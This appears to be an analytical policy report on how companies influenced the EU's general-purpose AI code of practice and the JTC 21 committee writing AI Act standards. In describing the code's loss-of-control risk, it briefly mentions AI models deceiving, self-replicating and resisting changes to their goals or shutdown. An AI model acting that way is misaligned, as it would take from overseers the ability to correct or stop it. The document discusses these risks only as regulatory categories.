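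Companies also had other ways to influence the law. *The lobbying ghost in the machine*, by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, describes the expert group as one channel for Big Tech during the early work on the AI Act, alongside direct lobbying for companies to assess their own high-risk systems. Metzinger's complaints that industry dominated the group and that the Commission ignored it could both be true, but companies would have gained less from their seats if the Commission didn't listen to the group.

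## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models

The European Commission gave companies seats in the group that wrote the 2019 guidelines. For the code of practice on general-purpose AI models, it left the drafting to 13 independent experts and asked companies only for comments. If companies had shaped the guidelines mainly through those seats, they should have had less influence on the code. But between November 2024 and July 2025, the experts softened or dropped several clauses that companies disliked, while keeping or strengthening others.

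### The drafters

The AI Office chose the 13 for their expertise, experience and independence, including having no financial interests, and tried to balance genders and regions, according to their opening statement in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). The office divided them into four working groups.

| Working group | Chairs | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|
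| 1. Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver (computer science), Alexander Peukert (copyright law) | Rishi Bommasani (AI research), Céline Castets-Renard (law) |
| 2. Risk assessment | Matthias Samwald (AI in medicine) | Marta Ziosi (AI governance), Alexander Zacherl (AI safety) |
| 3. Technical risk mitigation | Yoshua Bengio (machine learning) | Daniel Privitera (AI risk management), Nitarshan Rajkumar (AI policy) |
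| 4. Governance of risk | Marietje Schaake (technology policy) | Anka Reuel (computer science), Markus Anderljung (AI governance) |

The first group wrote the chapters on transparency and copyright, which apply to almost all providers. The nine people in the other groups wrote the chapter on safety and security, which applies only to the most advanced models. Several of the nine came from the small field that studies severe risks from such models. Rajkumar co-founded the British government's AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models, and Zacherl joined it early on, according to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. Anderljung came from GovAI, an AI governance research centre. Bengio, who also advises the United Nations, edited the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on risks from general-purpose AI. The two law professors,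 Peukert and Castets-Renard, worked in the first group, which did not write the list of risks.

### Ways to reach the drafters

Around 1,000 stakeholders took part, including officials and observers, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports nearly 400 approved organisations. It is not a neutral source, because Corporate Europe Observatory and its partner in the investigation, LobbyControl, are both campaign groups. They interviewed insiders, several of them anonymous, and obtained confidential lobby papers.

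| Participants | How they could reach the drafters |
|---|---|
| Model providers | Workshops with the chairs, plus everything open to other participants |
| Civil society, academics, rights holders and other companies | Working group meetings, polls and a written survey on each draft; civil society also had one workshop, after the third draft |
| EU member states | Meetings between the chairs and national officials, and a say in whether the finished code was adequate |
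| European Parliament | Presentations by the chairs to a group of members |
| AI Office | Selection of the drafters, legal advice and organisation |

The drafters had very little time to consider written comments. They published the first draft on 14 November 2024 and gave participants two weeks to respond. The feedback form, reproduced as COMMUNIA's *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024), asked for opinions on each measure. The drafters received 354 submissions and published a new draft three weeks after the deadline, warning in it that they might not yet have got to the clauses that were unchanged. An hour with a chair therefore probably gave a participant more influence than a long submission.

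Ordinary participants rarely got that hour. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that they had to submit questions in advance through the website Slido, where others could vote for them, and that the AI Office normally took the top ten. It says that during meetings they could react with emojis but could not comment in writing or unmute themselves. The Commission says participants could give verbal feedback. Both accounts may be right, because people could apply for speaking slots, though the deadline sometimes passed before they had seen the document under discussion.

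Voting on questions favours groups that can coordinate, and some participants did not know who the others were. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants and never received one. She wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up to find allies.

The reported list of companies invited to the provider workshops included 15 from the United States, nearly half the total. The Commission promised to share the minutes with everyone in the plenary, but Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said they never received them. Civil society groups had long asked for their own workshop. When they got one in March 2025, the organisers told them only minor changes were still possible, according to Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a free expression group.

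At a private meeting in January 2025, Google complained to the Commission that "model developers [were] heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". Providers did make up fewer than one in ten of the approved organisations. But the plenary did not vote on the text. The drafters decided which comments to accept, so access to them mattered more than how many organisations each side had.

Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier denied any "structural favouring" and said that all participants had the same channels (Kroet, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). His claim is hard to reconcile with the provider workshops, which the Commission itself had announced. A better defence of the workshops is that providers would have to carry out the measures and knew most about what was feasible. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the arrangement a possible compromise, because the AI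 Act had not obliged the Commission to include civil society.

### How the clauses changed

The drafters published three drafts and a final text, so their changes are easier to follow than the 2018 group's. The wording on three subjects changed in different directions.

| Subject | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
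| Discrimination | Mandatory: "Large-scale illegal discrimination of individuals, communities, or societies" | Mandatory: "model propensities causing large-scale illegal discrimination" | Optional: "risk to non-discrimination" | An example to draw on when listing possible risks |
| Loss of control | Mandatory: "inability to control powerful autonomous general-purpose AI models" | Mandatory, renamed "Loss of human oversight" | Mandatory, as "loss of control" | Mandatory: people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" |
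| External evaluation before release | "sufficient independent expert testing" | Only if the provider cannot show that the model adds no new risk, or lacks the expertise to assess it | Independent assessment, starting before release | Required, unless a similar model is already known to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available |

Taking discrimination off the main list also ended the requirement that providers define risk tiers for it. In the second draft, providers had to define tiers for every systemic risk they identified, including a level they would consider unacceptable. In the third, the drafters made tiers mandatory only for the four risks left on the main list: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

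If employers used a model to screen job applicants, the second draft of the code would have required its provider to look for large-scale illegal discrimination and decide how much was unacceptable. The third draft would have required an in-depth assessment of that risk only if the provider judged it reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities.

The drafters partly reversed this in the final text, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. When signatories compile possible risks, they have to draw on a list of examples that includes non-discrimination, privacy and the environment. But a risk still counts as systemic only if it is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant effect on the EU market and can spread at scale. A provider that finds its model no more discriminatory than older ones could probably stop assessing that risk.

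The entry on loss of control changed much less. In the first draft, the drafters listed the use of AI to speed up AI research as a separate risk. In the second draft, they moved it into loss of control, where it has remained. The final entry also covers deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in a model's goals.

According to the drafters' notes to the second draft, providers objected to strict requirements for external evaluation because there were still few qualified assessors and because outside assessment might turn into a system of prior approval. Other participants wanted mandatory testing. The drafters responded by limiting the duty to certain cases, but they strengthened it again in the third draft. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, welcomed that change in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), but noted a gap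 in the duty, since assessors had to examine only the risks that the provider had identified.

The final text makes outside evaluation the default. A provider can claim that no evaluator is available only if it looked early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Providers had opposed strict rules of this kind, so the clause is good evidence that the drafters did not simply write down what companies asked for.

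### Copyright

Companies fought hardest over copyright. A source at a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that their resistance to outside evaluation was "nothing compared to" their resistance on copyright. BusinessEurope, the employers' federation, called the copyright chapter "make or break".

The softening had begun by the second draft, earlier than the investigation suggests. Under the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), signatories that collect training data would "commit to ensure that they have lawful access" to protected works. The second draft required only "reasonable and proportionate efforts" to ensure lawful access.

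In the first draft, the drafters called for "reasonable copyright due diligence" on datasets from other companies. In the second, they specified that a provider should seek assurances from the supplier, consider whether they were plausible, and examine random samples if they were insufficient. In the third, they asked only for "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information".

The third draft also weakened the clause on output that copies protected works. The second draft had called for "best efforts" to prevent overfitting, in which a model memorises parts of its training data and may reproduce them. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the third called for "reasonable efforts to mitigate the risks" of infringing output.

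Some of the changes favoured rights holders. The first draft only encouraged providers to name a contact for rights holders, while the second made this a commitment and required larger providers to accept complaints. The third let them refuse complaints that were "manifestly unfounded or excessive", as ActuIA's *Code of good practices for general purpose AI* reports. The final code obliges signatories to respect paywalls and keep their web crawlers away from known piracy sites, according to Andrews's *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

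Each side accused the drafters of placing the burden of proof on it. Google and Microsoft argued that the early drafts would make them demonstrate compliance. Pfister Fetz complained that authors now had to prove that a company had used their work, even though nobody had asked them for permission.

### Backgrounds, lobbying or law

The drafters' backgrounds help explain what stayed on the risk list. Drafters who had built their careers working on severe risks from advanced AI kept loss of control in every version. After the first draft, CDT (2024) asked them to reconsider how they weighed theoretical catastrophes and to broaden the entry on discrimination. Some companies also disliked the drafters' priorities. Hugging Face, which was on the list for the provider workshops, repeatedly objected to the selected risks and wanted companies to focus on more immediate ones, according to its *EU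 AI Act* comments on the third draft.

But the same 13 people had twice put discrimination on the mandatory list before they took it off. Their backgrounds did not change between December and March, so backgrounds alone cannot explain why the list changed. Bengio's International AI Safety Report also covers bias, privacy and the environment.

Lobbying fits the timing better. In papers sent to member states, Google and Microsoft both argued that large-scale illegal discrimination should move to the optional risks, and Corporate Europe Observatory found that they had used identical wording. The drafters made that change in the next draft. The identical wording is strong evidence that the companies coordinated, or at least copied from a common source such as a trade association, but weaker evidence that they influenced the drafters, who were not sent the papers. The drafters could still have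 heard the argument in their meetings with national officials or in the provider workshops.

The drafters gave a legal reason for making some risks optional. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It then lists the kinds of harm that count, including harm to fundamental rights. The drafters read this to mean that a risk must first be specific to those capabilities, whatever kind of harm it involves. They added that the optional risks were "better addressed" elsewhere, such as in the Act's rules on AI systems and in data protection law.

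Critics read the Act more broadly. In *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025) cited a letter from the Act's lead negotiators, who wrote that a systemic risk could also arise simply because many people use a model. Caroli helped write the Act as a parliamentary adviser. CDT, where Lazaro Cabrera runs a programme, noted that the Act's introductory recitals list harmful bias and discrimination among the risks. It also argued that the other laws leave gaps. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

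The drafters have the better case on the literal wording. A recital can help interpret a law but cannot replace its definition, and older models discriminate too. CDT cites research in which larger models processed African American English better but showed more prejudice against its speakers. This suggests that making models more capable may not solve the problem, but it does not suggest that the problem is specific to more capable models.

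Still, the drafters did not apply the test evenly. They kept manipulation on the list, although less advanced models can also produce propaganda. They had also kept discrimination in the second draft, which quoted the same definition. Discrimination may have been vulnerable to removal because that draft described it as a risk from a model's "propensities", or tendencies, whereas the Act's definition refers to capabilities. A closer legal review might have caught this mismatch without any lobbying, since the drafters had written the second draft in a hurry and the AI Office was advising them on the law.

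Pressure from companies most probably gave the drafters a motive to shorten the list, and the Act's wording gave them a respectable reason. Their own priorities then helped decide what stayed on it. A panel with more discrimination lawyers might have fought harder for the clause, but it would have had to work with the same definition and under the same pressure from companies.

### The Commission's consultants

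The AI Office barred the drafters from having financial interests, but it was less strict about the firms that supported them. It hired two consultancies, Wavestone and Intellera, and a think tank, the Centre for European Policy Studies, where Andrea Renda of the 2018 expert group had been a fellow. All three had ties to model providers. Wavestone was helping French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant and won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Accenture, which works with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, had bought Intellera that year. The think tank's corporate members included Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

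In mid-2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl took the matter to the European Ombudsman, according to Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*. They argued that EU rules require the Commission to reject a contractor with a vested commercial interest. The Ombudsman had warned in a 2020 case about awarding such contracts to firms with a stake in the market concerned. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management who has studied conflict-of-interest rules for the European Parliament, told the campaigners that business ties are not automatically a conflict of interest, though they could be politically problematic.

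How much this mattered depends on what the consultants did. According to insiders, they organised meetings, collected questions and reviewed or summarised written comments. With hundreds of submissions and a few weeks per draft, the drafters may have relied heavily on these summaries, and a biased one could have led them to overlook an argument. However, nobody has presented an example of a biased summary, and the drafters could also hear from providers directly.

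### Objections to the final text

Industry groups remained critical of the code. Boniface de Champris of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, called the final version overly prescriptive and said it went beyond the Act. In a press release that Andrews quotes, de Champris said that the safety measures were now simpler but that the rules on copyright complaints and opt-outs had got worse. Meta had earlier described the second draft as "regulatory overreach", and the US government's mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose the code.

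Five members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who had led negotiations on the Act, objected from the other side. They alleged that the Commission had allowed last-minute cuts to public transparency and weaker provisions on risk. They also complained that most providers had reportedly received the full final draft while Parliament was not consulted. Shortly before the code was published, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) similarly alleged in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that a few leading US companies had exclusive access to the latest text. This is an opinion piece, though Nemitz had been a director at the Commission.

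If the allegation is true, this access may have mattered more than the workshops. Other participants had sent their last written comments by the end of March and could not respond to changes they had not seen. Yet Benifei said that he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright in the final draft. His account fits the partial return of discrimination to the text, and suggests that others besides companies could still influence it.

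The safety chapter's writers defended it in a statement published with the final text. They acknowledged "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints", but considered the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world. They had written it for only about 5 to 15 providers, and they urged the Commission to interpret the duties as covering only risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. By then nobody needed to persuade them of this narrow reading, so they had either believed in it from the start or come to believe in it.

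### The power to refuse

The code is voluntary and would be of little use if no large provider signed it, so the drafters and the Commission had to consider what companies would accept. An anonymous civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the drafters did not want to give companies everything, "but enough to get them to sign".

A company that refuses to sign the code must still comply with the AI Act. Nemitz and Oueslati argue that complying by other means takes more work than following the code, because the company must demonstrate that its own methods work equally well. The drafters could therefore be fairly strict before companies would find it easier to refuse. Beyond that point, a company could limit how strict the code is, much as the lone objector does in the strictness model, even without a seat on the panel.

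Companies that expected late or gentle enforcement of the AI Act had little to lose by refusing to sign the code, so any sign of weaker enforcement gave them less reason to sign. In early 2025 the Commission withdrew a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI, and Commissioner Henna Virkkunen promised that the code would not create "any extra burden". Technology companies were also pressing for a delay in enforcing the Act, which the Commission later ruled out.

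The companies' leverage also depended on how much the Commission wanted their signatures. Nemitz and Oueslati complain that some in the EU had treated the signatures as the measure of the code's success. They point out that the Commission could have approved the code without the companies, or even adopted a stricter version. If the Commission had said so early and convincingly, the companies' threats would have given them less leverage.

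Meta's threat not to sign the code gave it less leverage than it seemed to. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the company's top lobbyist said it would not sign without significant changes. But Nemitz and Oueslati write that Meta simply announced in February 2025, months before the final text, that it would not sign. The difference matters because drafters have a reason to make concessions to a company that might still sign, but not to one that will refuse whatever they write. Google, which only cast doubt on its participation, was probably in a stronger position.

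Civil society groups could walk away too, but with less effect. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, left the process after warning that AI-generated deepfakes, propaganda and errors threatened people's right to reliable information. The code did not need the group's signature, so its departure could damage the code's legitimacy but not prevent its use. Other groups stayed because they feared the text would become even weaker without them, although one representative worried that their presence would let the Commission "rubber stamp" it.

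### Signatures and enforcement

Most of the large Western providers signed the code in the summer of 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. xAI could do this because the code has three chapters, which the European Commission's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes as "separately authored".

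xAI accepted the chapter that covers external evaluation and loss of control but rejected the one that covers copyright. This fits the reports that copyright was the harder issue for companies. It also suggests that the drafters could be firmer on safety. Some large providers already let outsiders test their models, so the evaluation clause may have required little change from them.

In late 2026 the code is still voluntary, but the AI Office can now enforce the Act. If the lawyer Mätzler is right about how the office judges companies that did not sign the code, refusing to sign gives them less freedom than they might have expected.

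The safety chapter recommends regular reviews, perhaps every two years, with input from independent experts. But the code may be replaced before many reviews take place. Since the first draft, the 13 chairs and vice-chairs have described it as an interim measure until the EU has harmonised standards for these models. Unlike the drafting groups, standards committees are open to the companies' own employees.

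## The committees that write technical standards for AI

Employees of Microsoft, IBM, Huawei and many other companies sit on the committee that writes Europe's AI standards. The committee is now writing standards for high-risk AI systems, the AI Act's term for systems that can seriously harm people's health, safety or rights, such as software that screens job applicants. Providers that follow a harmonised standard are presumed to comply with the parts of the Act it covers, so most will probably follow one.

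Product standards used to cover matters such as how easily a toy catches fire. Corporate Europe Observatory cites the academics Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell, who observed that the AI Act is the first law to use harmonised standards as evidence that companies respect fundamental rights. The Act requires the risk that remains after a provider has taken precautions to be "acceptable", but it does not specify how much bias is acceptable in a hiring tool. The people who write the standard can decide this or leave the decision to each company.

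### How a European standard is made

The first standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, deals with quality management, meaning the procedures and records that a provider uses to keep its AI systems in line with the Act. Its history shows the usual stages:

1. The Commission requests a standard. It sent its request on AI to two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, in May 2023, and amended it in 2025 after the Act had passed.
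2. A joint committee takes on the work. CEN and CENELEC had set up theirs, JTC 21, in June 2021. The project on quality management won approval in October 2024, according to Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a newsletter article about the draft.
3. A working group writes the draft. Its members speak for themselves and their employers, not for their countries. An editor looks after the text, and a convenor judges whether the group has reached consensus.
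4. National standards bodies collect comments on the draft and vote on it. For EN 18286 they had 12 weeks, until 22 January 2026.
5. The rules then provide for a final vote of the national bodies. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*.
6. The Commission assesses the standard. If satisfied, it publishes a reference in the EU's Official Journal, and only then can providers rely on the presumption. EN 18286 reached this point on 14 October 2026, as Digital Policy Alert records.

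Countries hold the votes, but governments do not usually decide how to cast them. Each national body has a "mirror committee" of paying members who agree on the country's position. The public can also comment through the national bodies, though some make this easier than others. The German body, DIN (2026), listed CEN-CENELEC's draft, *prEN 18286* (2025), at €149.80 or more and took comments until 20 April, three months after the European deadline. The Greek body put the draft's text on its website.

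The Commission has no vote, but it can influence the text in other ways, such as by choosing which bodies write it. It left a third standards body, ETSI, out of the AI work, reportedly because it thought American and Chinese companies had gained the most influence there. If so, the Commission itself believed that a body's membership would affect its standards.

Seven Commission officials follow JTC 21 as observers. They explain the Act to the experts but do not write any of the text, as the European Commission told the European Ombudsman in February 2026. A year earlier, about a dozen officials had reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their structure, their scope and the level of detail in their requirements.

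For other laws, the Commission has hired the consultancy Ernst & Young to assess draft standards. The firm works for technology companies and has several people on JTC 21, so if it had assessed the AI standards, it would have been judging work by its own people. The Commission has said its own staff will assess these standards.

### One company in several seats

A company can join the standards body of every country where it has a branch, according to Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the consumer organisation BEUC. Multinationals can afford the membership fees. Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that a company may pay a consultant to attend where it has no office.

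A company with branches in six countries can argue for the same wording in six mirror committees, each of which helps decide a national vote. It can also send an expert from each country to the working group, and one of its employees may be the editor. A small firm with one office has only one route into the process, and it may not have anyone to spare.

Other members may not notice, because speakers at JTC 21 meetings give only their name and country. One anonymous expert described seeing people from seven countries raise their hands to make much the same point, and then realising that "they all have the same line manager".

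One objector can block a consensus, but the number of people on each side still matters because a convenor has to judge whether the members agree. Seven similar opinions from seven countries look like broad support, and a lone opponent may decide that objecting further isn't worth it.

Microsoft employees regularly lead at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. A head of delegation must present the position that the national committee agreed on, so Microsoft cannot cast Ireland's vote as it likes. But heads of delegation still have some discretion. One member told Corporate Europe Observatory, "You can abstain in a way that gets everyone else to object."

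Companies have also hosted or sponsored the committee's plenary meetings. The Irish standards body held one in Microsoft's Dublin office in February 2024, and Amazon sponsored another in Turin that November. When asked about the Dublin meeting, the Commission replied that national bodies take turns hosting and choose the venue, and that a university hosted the next meeting, in Bath (European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025)). Hosting or sponsoring a meeting is poor evidence that a company influenced the text of a standard.

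### Counting the members

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, so for its January 2025 report Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21". It also added people whom others had described as members, and found a few more through sources such as conference speaker profiles. This produced 143 names. For three national committees, it could use lists that the standards bodies had published.

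| Committee | People | Business | Academia | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 | 143 found | 54 from companies and 24 from consultancies (55%) | 23, including think tanks (16%) | 13 (9%) |
| France (AFNOR) | No total reported | More than half | 18% | 4% |
| United Kingdom (BSI) | 89 | More than half | About 20% | 2 (2%) |
| Netherlands | 52 | 30 (58%) | No figure reported | Fewer organisations than Philips has branches on the committee |

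Another 29 of the people found on JTC 21 belong to none of these groups. The British body still takes part in European standards work despite Brexit.

The Commission said that JTC 21 had more than 200 registered experts, so the search missed at least 57. If there were exactly 200, business would have had between 39% of the seats, if none of the missing people worked in business, and 68%, if all of them did. Both extremes are unlikely, but the sample alone cannot prove that business had a majority.

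Consultants seem more likely than civil servants to mention JTC 21 online, because advertising a seat on the committee can win them clients, while civil servants gain little from it. Corporate Europe Observatory's search may therefore have found too many consultants, though the organisation saw no reason to think that some kinds of member were more likely than others to mention the committee online.

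The sample also supports the claim that business dominates more strongly than the claim that Big Tech does. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms. Nearly a quarter, about 13 people, worked for American ones, and civil society had as many representatives. The largest companies stood out by having several people each. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees on the committee, while most European companies had one.

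The Commission has given conflicting accounts of the balance between industry and other experts. In January 2025 it acknowledged that industry had a majority, which it called a "functional feature" of technical standards. A year later, it told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. It cited a questionnaire that JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness had launched in March 2025.

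How consultants were classified may explain the contradiction. If the 24 consultants in Corporate Europe Observatory's sample of 143 people had called themselves independent, 62% of the sample would have counted as not coming from companies. Consultants do not have to name their clients, so nobody can say which total is closer to the truth. The questionnaire's results are behind a login, so outsiders cannot check how the task group classified people or how many replied.

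The national lists are better evidence, because the standards bodies drew them up and the committees they list decide the votes. But they cover only three countries, and many of the people listed do little. An officer of one national committee estimated that about 20 people kept track of the work and at most five wrote any of it. If that is typical, civil society's having two of the 89 British seats matters less than whether either of those members does any of the writing.

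### Risk to whom?

JTC 21's work on quality management shows how a text from a company-dominated committee can carry over to a European committee. In December 2023, the global standards bodies ISO and IEC had already published a standard on managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001. Its editor, Marta Janczarski of Microsoft, was also JTC 21's editor for the same item. A Huawei vice-president chaired the global committee, SC 42. People who attended both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that almost everyone at the global level came from Big Tech.

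European standards bodies are supposed to prioritize international standards that meet European needs, and more than a third of the standards in progress at JTC 21 closely resembled ISO/IEC texts. An expert who sat on both committees described "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" for JTC 21 to adopt ISO/IEC 42001.

The Commission objected to the standard's notion of risk. It said that ISO means risk to the organisation, whereas the AI Act is about risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

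The difference can change what a company has to do. If hiring software wrongly rejects some disabled applicants, the company that sells it risks lawsuits and bad publicity, and may weigh these against its profits. The risk to the company is small if few applicants ever learn why they were rejected, but the applicants lose the job either way. The expert who sat on both committees said that the ISO/IEC definition would have let companies "balance off profit against human rights".

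The standard 42001 was a poor match for the Act in other ways too. Sebastian Hallensleben, then JTC 21's chair, pointed out that it concerns an organisation and its processes, while the Act concerns products. A company can follow careful procedures and still sell a discriminatory system. Adam Leon Smith adds that 42001 leaves arbitrary choices to the provider, such as which measures to pick from a list of controls, and that an AI Act standard may not do this.

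Microsoft's editor probably inherited the definition, because ISO and IEC expect their standards to use a common definition of risk. A more varied global committee might have questioned it. Yet according to the expert, nobody did so at SC 42 "until we saw this in a regulatory frame in JTC21". Many company experts work on both committees. If some of them accepted the definition at SC 42 and questioned it at JTC21, the legal task made more difference than the membership.

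### How JTC 21 resolved the clash

The committee agreed to go through the subject line by line, departing from the international wording only where it had to. The dispute delayed the work on quality management by more than a year. Meanwhile, the AI Office indicated in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully match the AI Act, and the Commission ruled it unsuitable for the Act's article on quality management.

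The October 2025 draft of the European standard defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Harm means damage to people's health, interference with their fundamental rights, or damage to property or the environment. The definition does not include the provider's profits. When judging the severity of a risk to rights, the provider must consider how many people it affects, whether they are under 18, and whether the harm can be undone.

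The draft still keeps much of 42001. The drafters adapted its clauses on the duties of top management and on company policy, and copied unchanged its clause on keeping records of failures to meet requirements. One clause still deals with a risk to the organisation's own work, namely that its quality management system might not achieve its intended results. An annex helps companies that already use 42001 find the corresponding sections.

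Some protections are optional. An annex recommends that providers consult the people a system may affect, or human rights groups if that is impossible. A clause adapted from 42001, on channels for staff to report concerns, is also optional.

So the companies that wanted 42001 did not get it, even though business was well represented on JTC 21. The most likely reason is that the Commission can reject a standard. Companies could already use 42001, but to gain the presumption of compliance they needed a text that the Commission would accept. Adopting 42001 unchanged would have brought them nothing new. In the strictness model, this is a case where the fallback limits what one side can hold out for.

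Committee membership alone cannot explain the difference between the two standards. A Big Tech committee wrote one and a more mixed committee wrote the other, but JTC 21 also had a law to implement and officials present at its meetings.

Some interviewees suspected that large companies deliberately caused delays to keep the work at ISO and IEC. No interviewee offered direct proof of intent, and an honest disagreement can also take a year to resolve when members have to reach consensus.

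### Seats without votes

EU law gives small-business, consumer, worker and environmental interests a right to take part in standards work. One organisation represents each interest, and it receives EU funding but has no vote.

| Organisation | Represents | Average EU grants a year | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBS | Small businesses | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on quality and risk management |
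| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environment | €833,000 | Follows the work without much part in technical discussions |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Chairs the task group on inclusiveness |

These grants, which the Commission reported to the Ombudsman, cover standards on every subject, not only AI. The Commission says EU money offsets most of the organisations' costs. The organisations complain more about how they compare with companies. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC, the trade union confederation, said that collecting her side's comments while also attending meetings was a full-time job. Someone from another non-profit waited nine months for access to the documents.

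These groups have no vote, so they have to make their case while the working group is still drafting. They can object there like anyone else, and SBS supplies the convenor of the group responsible for EN 18286. Once the draft goes to the national bodies, these groups and other partner organisations can only comment. A union that loses an argument at that stage would have to win over national committees in which business often has most of the seats.

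They are even weaker at the global level. ISO and IEC do not admit them automatically, and Dornier said taking part would double the resources they need. They therefore had little chance to contest the concept of risk in ISO/IEC 42001 before it reached Europe.

It is hard to tell what the non-voting seats achieved. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), ANEC says its experts contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning and pushed for clear requirements. The draft's attention to children and consultation is what one would expect such groups to ask for. But the working group's minutes are not public, so outsiders cannot tell who proposed those passages or who opposed stronger ones.

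### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman about this secrecy. It wanted the Commission to get the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients and the committee's minutes published, and to improve the balance of interests. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in September. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the EU's Court of Justice had ruled that harmonised standards "form part of EU law". She found this difficult to reconcile with the Commission's earlier claim that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how they produced it.

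The Commission answered that a standard has no legal effect until the Official Journal refers to it, so the public's right to read the law does not extend to drafts and minutes. It added that publishing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. The Commission may be right about the law, but under its position the public gains a right to read the text only when it is too late to change it.

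CEN and CENELEC said they had done more than usual to inform people, through a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter on inclusiveness with about 500 subscribers. Their code of conduct is also somewhat less strict than Corporate Europe Observatory's quotation from it suggests. It forbids members to reveal who said something in a meeting, unless the information is in the official minutes or the speaker has consented.

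Corporate Europe Observatory proposed rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission called these unsuitable because members would have to declare that they had no conflict of interest, which would exclude AI providers and their expertise. That argument is weak, because the rules require declarations only from people who sit in a personal capacity, not from company representatives. JTC 21 could publish its members' employers without excluding anyone.

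In April 2026 Anjinho wrote that the Court had not decided whether the public interest also justified releasing minutes and lists of participants (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). She asked for a meeting to discuss what the Commission could legally demand of the standards bodies.

The European Ombudsman closed her case on the development of EU standards for AI on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, according to *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, that it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and that it was working to increase civil society's participation. But she encouraged it to press the bodies for more openness and made several suggestions.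 The headline of her announcement, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), mentions the call for transparency but not the finding in the Commission's favour.

The decision concerned the Commission's conduct, so it does not settle whether companies have too much weight on JTC 21. But it supports the view that the Commission's review is a real check, which fits what happened to 42001.

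### The standards in late 2026

EN 18286 was the first AI Act standard to appear. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as part of a set that will also cover risk management, cybersecurity and logging. The Commission accepted EN 18286 by citing it in the Official Journal, after rejecting ISO/IEC 42001 for the same subject.

A provider cannot rely on EN 18286 alone. In the standard's 2025 draft, the presumption of conformity for risk management applied only if the provider also had a risk management system that met a separate article of the Act. Another JTC 21 standard, prEN 18228, is meant to describe such a system, and the draft of EN 18286 takes its definition of risk from prEN 18228. The people who write prEN 18228 therefore have more say over how much risk is acceptable than those who wrote EN 18286.

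The committees have more time than they expected because the EU amended the AI Act in 2026 and postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. Systems for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, and others have until August 2028, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026). If the remaining standards are late or inadequate, the Commission can issue guidance or write common specifications itself. In February 2026 it said it had no plans for such specifications but would reconsider if the finished standards fell short.

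## National AI advisory panels compared

Companies can join standards committees on their own initiative, but governments choose who sits on their advisory panels. Germany's Data Ethics Commission, which worked in 2018 and 2019, had two industry members out of 16. The science council that President Donald Trump appointed in March 2026 had 12 industry members out of 13. If membership shapes advice, panels this different should disagree about whether AI needs binding rules.

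The four panels compared here are all European or American, so they cannot show whether the same patterns hold in Asia, Africa or Latin America.

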